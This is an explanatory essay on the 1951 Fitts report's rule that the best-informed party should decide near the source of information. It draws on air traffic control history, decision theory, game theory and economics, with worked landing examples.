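# Who should decide in human-machine systems: the rule that the best-informed party decides, close to the source of information

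## The 1951 air traffic report and its rule about who decides

A human-machine system is a set of people and machines that do one job together, such as an airliner with its crew and autopilot, or a power station with its operators and control equipment. Its designers have to settle who makes which decisions. An old and attractive answer is to give each decision to the party that knows most about it, and to have it made close to the source of that knowledge. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) stated this rule in two short sentences in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, writing about pilots and ground controllers. The same reasoning seems to apply to people and computers, but only under conditions that the two sentences leave almost entirely unstated.

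### Origin and authorship

The Air Navigation Development Board, which planned new navigation and traffic-control equipment for American aviation, paid for the study. The board dealt with both military and civil aviation, and its associated agencies were the Air Force, the Navy and the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), the federal authority for civil flying. The Air Force Department's *Boards and committees* (1948) was a regulation devoted to the board. Morris Viteles, who chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, first discussed the project in December 1949 with the psychologist Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and a CAA official. Fitts became the editor. Full-scale work started in June 1950. The group visited manufacturers, control centres and government agencies, had an assistant survey sixty controllers, and wrote a first draft during ten days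 in late August. After three major revisions and comments from more than 25 outside experts, the report appeared in March 1951.

The report gave the board mainly a research programme, with nine objectives and twenty-one problem areas, on topics such as instrument displays, airport lighting and the intelligibility of voice radio. Its advice on who should decide takes up one numbered paragraph.

Ten psychologists from eight laboratories wrote the report together. Several of them, including Alphonse Chapanis and Walter Grether, are now considered, along with Fitts, founders of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Fitts wrote in the preface that the authors neither wanted to assign credit for individual chapters nor thought it possible. "Fitts's principle" is therefore shorthand for the group's view, and nobody can say which of the ten formulated it.

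The shorthand can mislead. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the field has treated people as unreliable machine parts from its beginnings, and they quote Fitts as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The words come from Dupin, an early nineteenth-century writer on applied mechanics. Viteles quoted them in his foreword to illustrate the idea of fitting the worker to the machine, which psychologists were then giving up. Dupin went on to rank the worker above all other instruments, because a worker can observe and correct himself. Another of Hollnagel and Dekker's quotations, on the relative fallibility of people and machines, does come from the ten authors.

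### Pilots and controllers in 1950

Bryce Hartman, a full-time assistant on the project, described the working system in an appendix. A pilot who wanted a controlled flight first filed a flight plan with an airline dispatcher, a control tower or one of several other offices, which telephoned it to an air route traffic control centre. An assistant controller copied it down and put it in a file. When the pilot was ready to leave, he asked for a clearance, which was permission to fly the plan. The controller for the first stretch of airway compared the proposed path with the other flights in the area, consulted the controllers of neighbouring stretches, and sent a clearance back along the same chain. The pilot could accept or refuse it. If he refused, the two sides exchanged more messages until they agreed on a clearance.

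Once in the air, the pilot reported his position by radio at each fix, a known reference point on the route. Usually a communications station took the message and telephoned it to the controller at the centre, who wrote it on the flight's paper strip and estimated what the traffic would look like fifteen minutes later. Near the destination, an approach controller in the airport tower took over and brought the aircraft through the queue. A local controller in the same tower handled the landing, and a ground controller directed the taxiing.

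These jobs overlapped. Regulations made the pilot responsible for the safety of his aircraft, while the local controller was responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart around the airport. Hartman described the controller's authority as "primarily advisory" because the pilot was responsible for safety there. Pilots occasionally rejected a local controller's directions, and he then issued new ones. Hartman attributed much of the conflict in authority to the responsibilities that regulations gave pilots. He noted that the control centres, aware of the overlap, sometimes began a clearance with "ARTC advises", where ARTC stood for air route traffic control. Controllers' plans could also conflict with each other. A local controller might plan to turn two departing aircraft in opposite directions, so that they could leave closer together, when the approach controller had already chosen one of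 those directions for an arrival.

Decision authority is the right to choose an action and have it carried out without another party's approval. On an ordinary route in 1950, neither the controller nor the pilot fully had it, because the controller had to grant the clearance and the pilot had to accept it. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* still makes that pilot "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, and allows him or her to depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Such a regulation establishes who must answer for the flight, but it gives a designer little help in deciding which choices a pilot is well placed to make, which was the question the ten psychologists faced.

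### The wording of the rule

Chapter III of the report covers basic questions of design, and its section C, on dividing primary responsibility between human operators, gives the 1951 rule as two related principles on page 9. "Other things being equal," Fitts and colleagues wrote, "the person who is best informed obviously is the best person to make decisions." They added that "decisions should be made near the point where basic information is derived", because this avoids long chains of communication.

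Their examples divide information by where it arises. Pilots have direct access to the aircraft's altitude, operating condition, icing and remaining fuel, so they are the natural people to make flight and navigation decisions on the spot. Controllers have direct access to the weather, traffic load and schedules over a wide area, which people on the ground observe or store, so they should plan and coordinate the flow of traffic. The authors wanted both to have every possible help with analysis and computation, from other people or from machines.

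Here, a source of information is the place where someone or something first observes or measures a fact, such as a cockpit, a radar station or a sensor. The best-informed party is the one whose information would most improve the particular decision, even if another party has more information overall. Suppose a controller knows the positions of thirty aircraft, and the pilot of one of them can see ice forming on the wing. The pilot is better informed about whether to leave the cloud, but the controller is better informed about which aircraft should land next. The best-informed party can therefore change several times in one flight.

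The report came near to this idea in its next chapter, which used Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's measure of information from communication theory. The measure depends on how far a message narrows the choices open to the person who receives it. A pilot who is only waiting for permission to take off needs a single yes-or-no signal, which is one bit. A choice among N alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so a choice among twenty takes at least five yes-or-no signals. A long message may hold very little information. Air Force researchers had found that messages from aircraft to control towers were between 75 and 90 per cent redundant, because an experienced tower operator already knew most of what was coming. The measure counts alternatives but does not account for what is at stake. A message about which of two parking stands is free and a message about whether the runway is clear each hold one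 bit, though no pilot would value them equally.

The largest qualification in the rule is "other things being equal", which the authors did not explain. Workload is clearly one of the other things, since their next numbered principle asks for a fair sharing of work, but readers have to guess at the rest. The authors also cited no evidence for the rule. A few lines earlier they had conceded that very little research existed to guide such choices, and that it would be hard to get. An experimenter would have to operate a control system, or a good simulation of one, under several divisions of responsibility, give each a fair trial and measure the results objectively. For the broadest questions of this kind, they advised the board to make extensive use of expert consultants. They wrote "obviously" where they would normally have cited data. The rule is a maxim rather than an experimental finding,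 though it has some value because it reflects the judgement of ten people who knew the field well.

The 1951 rule appears to cover only decisions made by people. The sentence that introduces it leaves some room for machines, because it mentions general rules for dividing responsibilities "between different men, and between men and machines". But the section is about human operators, the rule itself refers to a "person", and both examples concern people, with machines present only as aids to calculation. Replacing "person" with "party", so that a computer can be the best-informed decider, extends the 1951 rule and needs a separate argument.

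The rule is difficult to apply to people and machines because it opens by assuming that other things are equal. A trained pilot and a trained controller know quite different things at a given moment but think in similar ways, so it is fair to treat other things as roughly equal and let the better-informed one decide. The same authors denied that a person and a machine are equal in this way, and they listed the differences on the next page.

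### The Fitts list

That list has become much better known than the rule. The authors developed it on pages 6 to 8 and summarised it on page 10 as eleven statements about people and "present-day machines".

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
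| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list compares abilities, while the rule compares information, so they can easily give different answers. A pilot and a controller have the same human abilities, so the list gives no reason to prefer either, but the rule distinguishes them by what each can see. A computer on the ground may calculate faster than any pilot, which favors it on one line of the list, but if it receives no report of ice, it lacks the fact the decision depends on. Machines now find patterns and reason inductively, so several entries in the left-hand column are out of date. The authors had warned that they could not foresee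 what engineers would build. No advance in machine ability makes the rule false in that way, though a new sensor or radio link can change who should decide by giving a fact to a different party.

Designers took the list as a recipe for function allocation, the choice of which tasks go to people and which to machines, and assigned each task to whichever does it better. The list has long been used this way and has been heavily criticised. In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make such a list. Its most thorough defenders, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, treat it as a scientific theory about the choices designers have already made, not as an instruction for the next design. They judge it plausible, simple and general, and credit it with capturing the main regularity of automation,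 which is that functions pass to machines where machines perform better. They accept that not all eleven statements still hold. Their defence is reasonable, but a description of what designers do doesn't settle what they ought to do. And since "better" here includes speed and cost as well as precision, the regularity is close to the claim that designers automate whatever they find worth automating.

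De Winter and Dodou also reply to an objection that goes back to Nehemiah Jordan in 1963. The objection is that describing a human task in terms that allow comparison with a machine goes a long way towards specifying a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to end with a machine replacing the person. They reply that the 1951 authors credited people with exactly those abilities that resist mechanical description, such as induction and judgement. This reply is weaker now that machines can do induction.

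Dekker and Woods (2002) make the main criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, where they reject the question of who does what. Lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", abbreviated in the title as MABA-MABA, are based on the assumption that a designer can substitute a machine for a person at one task without changing the remaining work. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms human practice, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines get along together.

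In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), Nicky Mol and colleagues had 26 people share an abstract blending task with a robot and compared four ways of dividing control of position and force. In the arrangement that fits the list, the person guided the position and the robot handled the force. This did better than the reverse on several measures, and participants found it more useful and satisfying than working without the robot's help. The result supports the list for one physical task with fixed roles, but it doesn't address Dekker and Woods' concern about what happens to a job after a machine has been part of it for a while.

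Specialists still argue about function allocation. Michael Rayo, an associate professor in Columbus, Ohio, asked colleagues who work on AI to drop the term and study how people and machines act jointly and move between arrangements, in an undated forum post titled *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?* Rayo added that the early reports don't really contain the tidy version of function allocation that software engineers now accept without question. The 1951 report supports this point, stating that one cannot fix people's responsibilities without knowing the equipment, or choose the best equipment without some thought about the responsibilities.

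The criticism also applies to the 1951 rule, because who is best informed depends partly on who has been doing the work. Fitts and colleagues gave the example of a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment and loses some skill at landing by hand. *The generative paradox* (2026) makes the general point for AI and counts the capability that people gain or keep as one of the outcomes of an allocation. People can lose knowledge in a similar way. A pilot who no longer makes a certain decision has less reason to watch for the facts behind it. After a few years, a designer who asks which party is better informed may get a different answer, partly because of the earlier design.

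## Why better information improves a decision, and what has to be equal

Fitts and colleagues wrote "obviously" without giving an argument, but there is a good one. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a short proof that a person choosing alone never expects to do worse by looking at free information first. Because the 1951 rule compares two different people, rather than one person with and without a fact as the proof does, it needs further assumptions, and the phrase "other things being equal" has to cover all of them.

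### The landing example

A pilot approaches an airport after snowfall and must either land or divert to another airport. The runway may be good or poor. Going by past experience of such weather, the pilot puts the probability that it is good at 0.8. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Runway good (probability 0.8) | Runway poor (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 10 | −100 |
| Divert | 0 | 0 |

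The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Landing has an 80% chance of a payoff of 10 and a 20% chance of a loss of 100, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Diverting has an expected value of 0, so a pilot with no other information diverts, even though the runway is probably fine.

Now suppose that someone inspects the runway and radios "good" or "poor" before the pilot has to choose. Let q be the accuracy of this message, meaning the probability that it matches the true condition of the runway, whichever condition that is. A pilot who lands only on "good" will land on a good runway with probability 0.8q and on a poor one with probability 0.2(1 − q). The expected value of this plan is

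0.8q × 10 − 0.2(1 − q) × 100 = 28q − 20.

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing it instead of before. If a message to a pilot is accurate with probability q = 0.9, the pilot's expected payoff from acting on it is 5.2. Without the message, the pilot would divert, for a payoff of 0, so the message is worth 5.2. A perfectly accurate message would be worth 8.

The formula turns negative when q falls below 5/7 (about 0.71). A pilot who receives such an inaccurate message does better to ignore it and divert, so its value is zero. A message with an accuracy of 0.7 still contains information in Shannon's sense, since "good" raises the probability of a good runway from 0.8 to 0.90. But landing is better than diverting only above 0.91, so the pilot diverts whichever message arrives. The same message would have some value if landing on a poor runway meant a loss of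 20 instead of 100. The pilot would then land without any message, for an expected gain of 4, and could raise this to 4.4 by following the message.

Better information can raise the expected value of a decision without making every flight safer. A pilot who follows the 90 per cent message lands on a good runway in 72 flights out of 100 and on a poor one in 2, while a pilot who always diverts never lands on a poor one. Following the message still has the higher expected value, because 72 gains of 10 outweigh two losses of 100. If a loss of 100 understates an accident, the figure should be higher, and at 360 or more the pilot should divert even after "good".

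### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decider

Information gives a person more plans to choose from without removing any, because, as the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954, "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). An informed person can take the same action an uninformed person would, whatever they observe, or choose an action that depends on the observation.

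In 1967, I. J. Good published a three-page note containing the best-known proof that better information improves a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and the puzzle that prompted it. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based only on the jockey's name. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is not clear why one is better. Good answered that a person who acts on the fuller evidence expects to gain more.

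Let P(i) be the probability of state i, such as a good runway, and u(i, j) the payoff of action j in that state. Let P(k | i) be the probability of receiving message k when the state is i. A person who chooses without the message picks the single action with the highest expected value:

V₀ = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(i) u(i, j).

A person who waits for the message can pick a different action for each k. Weighting each case by its probability gives

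V₁ = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j).

One of the messages is bound to arrive, so the probabilities P(k | i) add up to 1 in every state, and V₀ can be split up by message too:

V₀ = maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j).

Both expressions add up the same terms. But V₀ allows only one action for the whole sum, while V₁ allows the best action for each message, so V₁ can never be smaller. The two are equal only if some one action is best after every message. With a 90 per cent message, the landing example gives these terms:

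| Message | Land | Divert | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| "Poor" | 0.8 − 18 = −17.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −12 | 0 | 5.2 |

The uninformed pilot has to choose a column and gets 0 at best. The informed pilot chooses the better entry in each row.

Frank Ramsey proved a version of this before Good, in a two-page manuscript note written in the 1920s and published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published another version in 1931, using a gambler who makes a series of bets. As Torsell reconstructs it, Hosiasson gave two arguments. The first assumes that the gambler's probabilities match the real frequencies, and shows that a better-informed gambler actually wins at least as much as a less-informed one. The second drops this assumption and shows only that the gambler's expected winnings, calculated from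 the gambler's own probabilities, are at least as high with better information.

Good's theorem concerns what the decider expects, so false confidence in a source can still leave a pilot worse off than having no source. A pilot who believes that a message is 90 per cent accurate expects 5.2 from following it. If the inspector is really guessing at random, q is 0.5 and following the message is worth −6 on average.

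Wheeler argues, against the usual view, that the theorem does not hold for every lone decider who reasons consistently, because a reasonable person may have only a range of probabilities for an event. For example, Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup, but would not sell one for less than 90, and has no single fair price in between.

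This could cause trouble in the landing example with the lower loss of 20, where landing without a message is worth 4. Suppose the message now comes from a new sensor that an engineer may have wired backwards, and the pilot knows only that its accuracy is between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the message, the probability of a good runway is exactly 0.8. Afterwards, whether the sensor shows "good" or "poor", it could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.97. A pilot who judges each option by its worst case will then divert either way and get 0, so this pilot would have done better to refuse the free message. As Savage would have pointed out, the pilot is free to ignore the sensor, but a pilot who follows the worst-case rule will not ignore it. *Can free evidence be bad?* concludes more generally that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for choosing with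 them.

### What has to be equal

Savage's argument works because the informed and the uninformed decider are the same person. When they are two people, the better-informed one can copy the other's plan only if he or she has the same options, the same skill and enough time, and will want to copy it only if the two have the same goals. "Other things being equal" has to cover all these conditions. *The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, sets out what Good's proof assumes about a single person, and those assumptions include most of the same conditions.

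The proof assumes that the same options remain open after the observation, and that observing does not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry. A pilot who circles while waiting for a runway inspection may burn the fuel needed to reach the other airport. Once landing is the only option left, even a perfect message cannot improve the decision. Two parties may also have different options from the start, since a controller can advise a pilot to land but cannot fly the approach.

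Time matters because Good's theorem covers only information that takes no time or other resources to get and use. The 90 per cent message is worth 5.2, so if waiting for it would use up fuel and time worth 6, the pilot should divert at once. A party that already has the information doesn't have to wait for it, which is one reason to let that party decide.

Skill includes drawing the right conclusion and acting on it. Skyrms notes that Good's decider has to be certain of doing both, and imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst option. Ordinary lack of skill can have a similar effect. Suppose one pilot knows the exact state of the runway but mishandles one in ten landings on a good runway, at a loss of 100. Landing on a good runway is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so this pilot should always divert and gains nothing from perfect knowledge.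 A more reliable pilot with the 90 per cent message still expects 5.2, so the less informed pilot should decide.

Goals have to match because a decider uses information to get what he or she wants. In Good's proof, this means that a person's preferences stay the same before and after the observation. Between two people, the requirement is much stronger. It is not met if, for instance, diverting brings a loss of 70 that falls only on the informed party. That party would then land whichever message it received, and everyone else would be back at −12.

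Even when all four conditions hold, the rule matters in practice only if communication is slow, incomplete or prone to error. If the informed party could pass on everything relevant instantly and accurately, the other party would be just as well informed and, with equal goals and skill, would make the same choice, so it would not matter who decided. The second half of the 1951 rule, about deciding near the source, therefore helps explain why the first half is needed.

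### When nobody is simply the best informed

The rule also assumes that one party is better informed than the other. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this can be said regardless of the decision being made. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment as any procedure whose outcome depends on the unknown state, such as a runway inspection. Under a definition Blackwell adopted from three colleagues, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any expected result that a person using the second can.

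Since nobody can check every decision problem, Blackwell looked for a simpler test. The test is whether the outcome of the first experiment can be scrambled at random, without looking at the true state, so that it has the same statistical behaviour as the outcome of the second. If it can, the second experiment is a noisy version of the first, and nobody could ever prefer it. For the same reason, a relay that makes random errors cannot improve a message. Blackwell proved that passing this test always makes the first experiment more informative, and that the converse holds when there are only two states, such as a good or poor runway. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that limit in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

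In many pairs of experiments, neither passes the test against the other, and which one is more useful can depend on the size of the possible loss, even if the information each provides stays the same. Suppose that two inspectors examine the runway in the landing example. The strict one never passes a poor runway but also rejects half of the good ones. The lenient one passes every good runway and half of the poor ones. With a loss of 100 on a poor runway, a pilot who follows the strict inspector expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. Following the lenient inspector would bring 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so the pilot would do better to ignore that inspector and divert for 0. With a loss of 20, the pilot can expect 4 by landing regardless of any report, and the strict inspector's report doesn't improve on that. The lenient inspector's report raises the expected value to 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.

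Blackwell gave an example of this from sampling. A statistician knows that 10 per cent of people have one trait and 30 per cent have another, and wants to know whether the two traits are independent or linked in a specified way. Blackwell's result implies that examining people with the first trait, the rarest group, is the most informative method for every purpose, and examining people without it is the least informative. The other two methods are examining people with the second trait and examining people without it, and neither is more informative than the other for every purpose. An ordering that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked is called a partial order.

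Pilots and controllers are often in the unranked position, because each has facts that the other lacks. Take an aircraft in cloud that can either stay at its height or descend. There is an even chance that ice is forming on the wings, which only the pilot can see, and an even chance that another aircraft is below, which only the controller can see. The two chances are independent. Descending always costs 2 in fuel. In the first version the ice is mild, so staying in it costs 10, while the other aircraft is close, so descending towards it costs another 100. In the second version the ice is severe and costs 100, and the traffic is distant and adds only 10. The expected cost of the best choice depends on which facts the decider has:

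| | Neither fact | Ice only (pilot) | Traffic only (controller) | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ice, close traffic | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Severe ice, distant traffic | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

In the first version the controller is better informed. The pilot would stay at the same height with or without ice, because descending without knowing about the traffic is too dangerous, so knowing about the ice is of no use by itself. In the second version the pilot is better informed, because the controller would choose to descend whatever the traffic. Each of them knows the same things in both versions, and only the stakes differ.

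In the first row, knowing about the ice is worth nothing to someone who doesn't know about the traffic, but 0.5 to someone who does. So a designer cannot always value the pilot's facts and the controller's facts separately and give the decision to whoever has the larger total. Fitts and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing examples in which one side's facts clearly matter more, such as fuel for the pilot and the traffic load for the controller. A designer can apply their rule directly to these decisions. For other decisions, "best informed" means something only once someone has specified the decision and its stakes, and the answer may be to bring the facts together before anyone decides.

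### When others know that a player is informed

Savage's reply that a person can always ignore information fails when other people respond to what they think that person knows. The classic case is George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones, so they fear paying a good price for a bad car. They may refuse to buy at all, so the dealer can lose sales by knowing more than they do.

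Wheeler presents a small game by the economist Martin Osborne that makes the effect exact. There are two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and Player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right at the same time. In one version of the game, the payoffs in the first state are as follows, with Player 1's first in each pair:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
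| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the second state the Middle and Right columns change places.

If neither player knows the state, Middle and Right each give Player 2 an average payoff of 0.75 against Top and 1.5 against Bottom. Left gives 1 against Top and 2 against Bottom, so Player 2 chooses Left. Player 1 can predict this and chooses Bottom, and both players get 2.

Now suppose Player 2 learns the state, and Player 1 knows this. Player 2 does best with Right in the first state and Middle in the second, whatever Player 1 does. Since Player 2 will never choose Left, Bottom would give Player 1 0, so Player 1 switches to Top. Player 1 now gets 1 and Player 2 gets 1.5, which is half a point less than Player 2 got without the information, even though the information was free and perfectly accurate. The loss comes entirely from Player 1 knowing that Player 2 is informed. If Player 2 had learned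 the state in secret, Player 1 would still have chosen Bottom and Player 2 would have got 3. Player 2 could promise to ignore the information and choose Left, but Player 1 would have no reason to believe it.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses a similar effect in a market where one of two producers chooses its output before the other. The price is 1 minus their total output, and production is free. If the second producer cannot see the first one's choice, each makes a profit of 1/9. If it can, the first producer commits to a larger output, the second has to cut back, and the second's profit falls to 1/16. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) constructed examples of almost every possible pattern, including ones where information helps both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, and ones where it harms both.

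These losses occur only when the players want different things. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) contrasts general games with teams, whose members all receive the same payoff. More information cannot hurt a team that follows its best joint plan, because the plan can include ignoring it. A pilot and a controller who both care only about a safe and punctual flight are a team in this sense, so neither has a reason to avoid learning something.

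A milder problem can arise even when people mostly want to act together. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes two players who each decide whether to invest in a project. The project's quality is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability (the middle figure can be any number between 0.5 and 1). If both invest, each receives the quality. A player who invests alone receives the quality minus 1, and one who stays out receives 0. The first player knows the quality. The second sees only a signal, which is always bad when the quality is −1, always good when it is 2, and good or bad at random when it is 0.75.

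The game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone. In it, the second player follows the signal, and the first invests when the quality is 0.75 or 2. At the two extreme qualities, the players act alike and receive the same payoffs. At 0.75, the first player invests without knowing whether the second will, and expects ½ × 0.75 − ½ × 0.25 = 0.25. The second player expects ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, because that player stays out after a bad signal and invests after a good one, which comes only when the first player is investing too. The better-informed player knows the project's quality but has to guess what the partner will do. Awaya and Krishna note that they are comparing the two players with each other, not claiming that the first player would gain by knowing less.

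## Why decide near the source: delay, error and knowledge that is hard to send

When the facts for a decision are in one place and the authority to make it is in another, a designer can send the facts to the decider or give the decision to someone who already has the facts. Fitts and colleagues preferred to move the decision because this avoided long chains of communication. That reason is stronger when messages lose more information along the way, and in 1950 they could lose a great deal.

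### The relay chain of 1950

Pilots radioed their position to a communications station, which passed it to the control centre by telephone. Most centres had no direct radio link with aircraft, so they usually sent a changed clearance back through a station or an airline's own radio, and any question about it had to go the same way. Each of these messages needed at least one relay, meaning a person or device that passes information from its source to the decider.

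In a survey appended to the report by Fitts and colleagues, Bryce Hartman asked 35 chief and senior controllers at route centres, and 25 at airport towers, what was slowing them down. Communication lags were named by 34 of the 35 route controllers. They described delays of 4 minutes in contacting other centres as common, and delays of up to 12 minutes as frequent when an airline office or other agency had to relay the message. When traffic reached a centre's limit, communication was usually the first function to break down. Controllers in the same room seldom used their internal telephones to coordinate flights, and instead walked over to each other or, when busy, shouted.

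Delays in relaying came up in 32 of the 35 interviews and errors in relaying in only 3. Errors may still have been common but underreported, since a controller waiting on the telephone knows about the delay but can miss a wrong altitude that sounds plausible. The figures are also opinions and estimates, and Fitts and colleagues wrote that little could be said for surveying opinions when an alternative was available.

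The controllers wanted a different remedy from the one in the 1951 rule. Twenty-six of the 35 asked for a direct radio channel to aircraft, which would get them information faster and leave the decisions with them. Six complained that they had too little control over aircraft flying direct routes and too little information about them. The survey therefore supports the premise that long chains cause problems, but it doesn't show that pilots should make more of the decisions. Direct radio also has limits. Tower controllers already talked to pilots by radio, and 15 of the 25 complained of congested frequencies and 8 of delays in relaying information.

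### What errors and delays cost

The landing example shows how quickly relays can reduce the value of a message. An inspector's report on the runway is right 90 per cent of the time and is worth 5.2 to a pilot who receives it directly. Suppose it passes through a relay who reverses one report in ten, changing "good" to "poor" or "poor" to "good". The pilot now receives a correct report if the inspector and the relay are both right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if both are wrong and their errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The accuracy falls to 0.82, and the formula from the original example, 28q − 20, gives a value of 2.96. After n such relays, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ.

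| Relays | Accuracy of the report | Value if errors go unnoticed | Value if each relay loses one report in ten and the pilot knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.96 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 1.17 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0 | 3.79 |

Each relay passes the report on correctly nine times out of ten, but after three relays even a good inspection's report is less than 5/7 accurate. Below that threshold, the pilot does better to ignore the report and divert.

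The last column assumes that a relay who cannot make out a report says so instead of guessing. The pilot then diverts because there is no report, which does far less harm than landing on the basis of a false one. This is a reason to have people repeat important messages back to the sender, since doing so turns some hidden errors into known ones. However, repeating messages makes the exchange longer on a channel that may already be crowded.

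Relays can also change who is best informed. Suppose the pilot can see the runway through haze and judges its condition correctly 80 per cent of the time. Acting on that judgement is worth 2.4. The inspector's report is better than the pilot's judgement if it arrives directly or through one relay, but worse if it arrives through two.

Delay works differently, because a report can arrive word for word as the inspector gave it and still be out of date. Suppose that in each minute there is a 5 per cent chance of a snow shower, or a visit from a snowplough, that changes the runway so much that the old report says nothing about it. The probability of a good runway then goes back to 0.8. A pilot who goes on trusting the report will land whenever it says "good", which happens 74 per cent of the time, and each of these landings is worth −12 on average. That makes −8.88. If r is the probability that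 nothing has changed since the inspection, following the report is worth

5.2r − 8.88(1 − r).

Applied to the delays that the controllers described, with a slowly changing runway for comparison, this gives:

| Age of the report | Value with a 1% chance of change per minute | Value with a 5% chance of change per minute |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 minutes | 4.65 | 2.59 |
| 12 minutes | 3.60 | 0 |

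The faster the situation changes, the sooner a report loses its value. A report keeps some value for about 46 minutes on the slowly changing runway and about nine minutes on the other. The zero in the table assumes the pilot knows how old the report is. A pilot who mistakes a 12-minute-old report for a new one will follow it and lose 1.27 on average, so the time of an observation can matter as much as its content.

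*Manual control theory applied to air traffic controller-pilot cooperation* estimated the delays when an aircraft strays towards another near closely spaced runways. The controller has to detect the error, decide and speak, and then the pilot and the aircraft have to respond. On the data then available, the human delays were comparatively unimportant, and substantial improvement would need new radar, computers and data links. Giving the decision to someone else would not help much if that person had to wait for the same radar.

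### Knowledge that is costly to send

All these calculations concern a single word, "good" or "poor", but much useful knowledge does not fit into a word. The best-known argument for leaving such knowledge where it is comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He thought planners overrated scientific knowledge and overlooked "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. A planning office could add up the empty cargo space in the country, but the total would not show which ship is half empty, in which port, or when it sails. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the shipper relies on those differences.

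Hayek concluded in 1945 that the decision must be left to the "man on the spot", which is close to the 1951 rule from another field. But he added that the man on the spot cannot decide on local facts alone, and also needs some information about the rest of the economy. Prices provide this information in a very short form. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. So only a small summary has to be sent, and the detailed knowledge can stay where it is. Likewise, a pilot flying to a busy airport can manage with a landing time instead of the positions of thirty other aircraft, although somebody has to work out landing times that fit together.

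Jensen and Meckling (1992) pointed out in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that Hayek never mentioned the cost of transferring knowledge, although his whole argument depends on it. They centred their own argument on this cost, defining specific knowledge as knowledge that is costly to transfer between people and general knowledge as knowledge that costs little to transfer, with many degrees in between. Knowledge is transferred only if the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it. Buying a physics textbook, for example, does not transfer knowledge of physics, which is why students pay so much for teaching.

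They also noticed a less obvious reason why knowledge takes effort to transfer, which is that people have to send a whole collection of facts to be sure of including the one that matters. After something has gone wrong, people can often point to one fact that would have changed the decision and that someone could have passed on in a sentence, but nobody knew beforehand which fact it would be. For example, a pilot may know that a particular aircraft pulls slightly to the left under heavy braking. To be sure of having this fact on the day the runway is icy, a controller would have to learn thousands of similar facts about every aircraft in the area, and would never use most of them.

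Cheap modern links weaken Hayek's point about statistics, because they can carry the particulars themselves, such as a video picture of a half-empty hold, without reducing them to an average. Jensen and Meckling's point still holds, because someone at the other end has to find the important detail and understand it in time.

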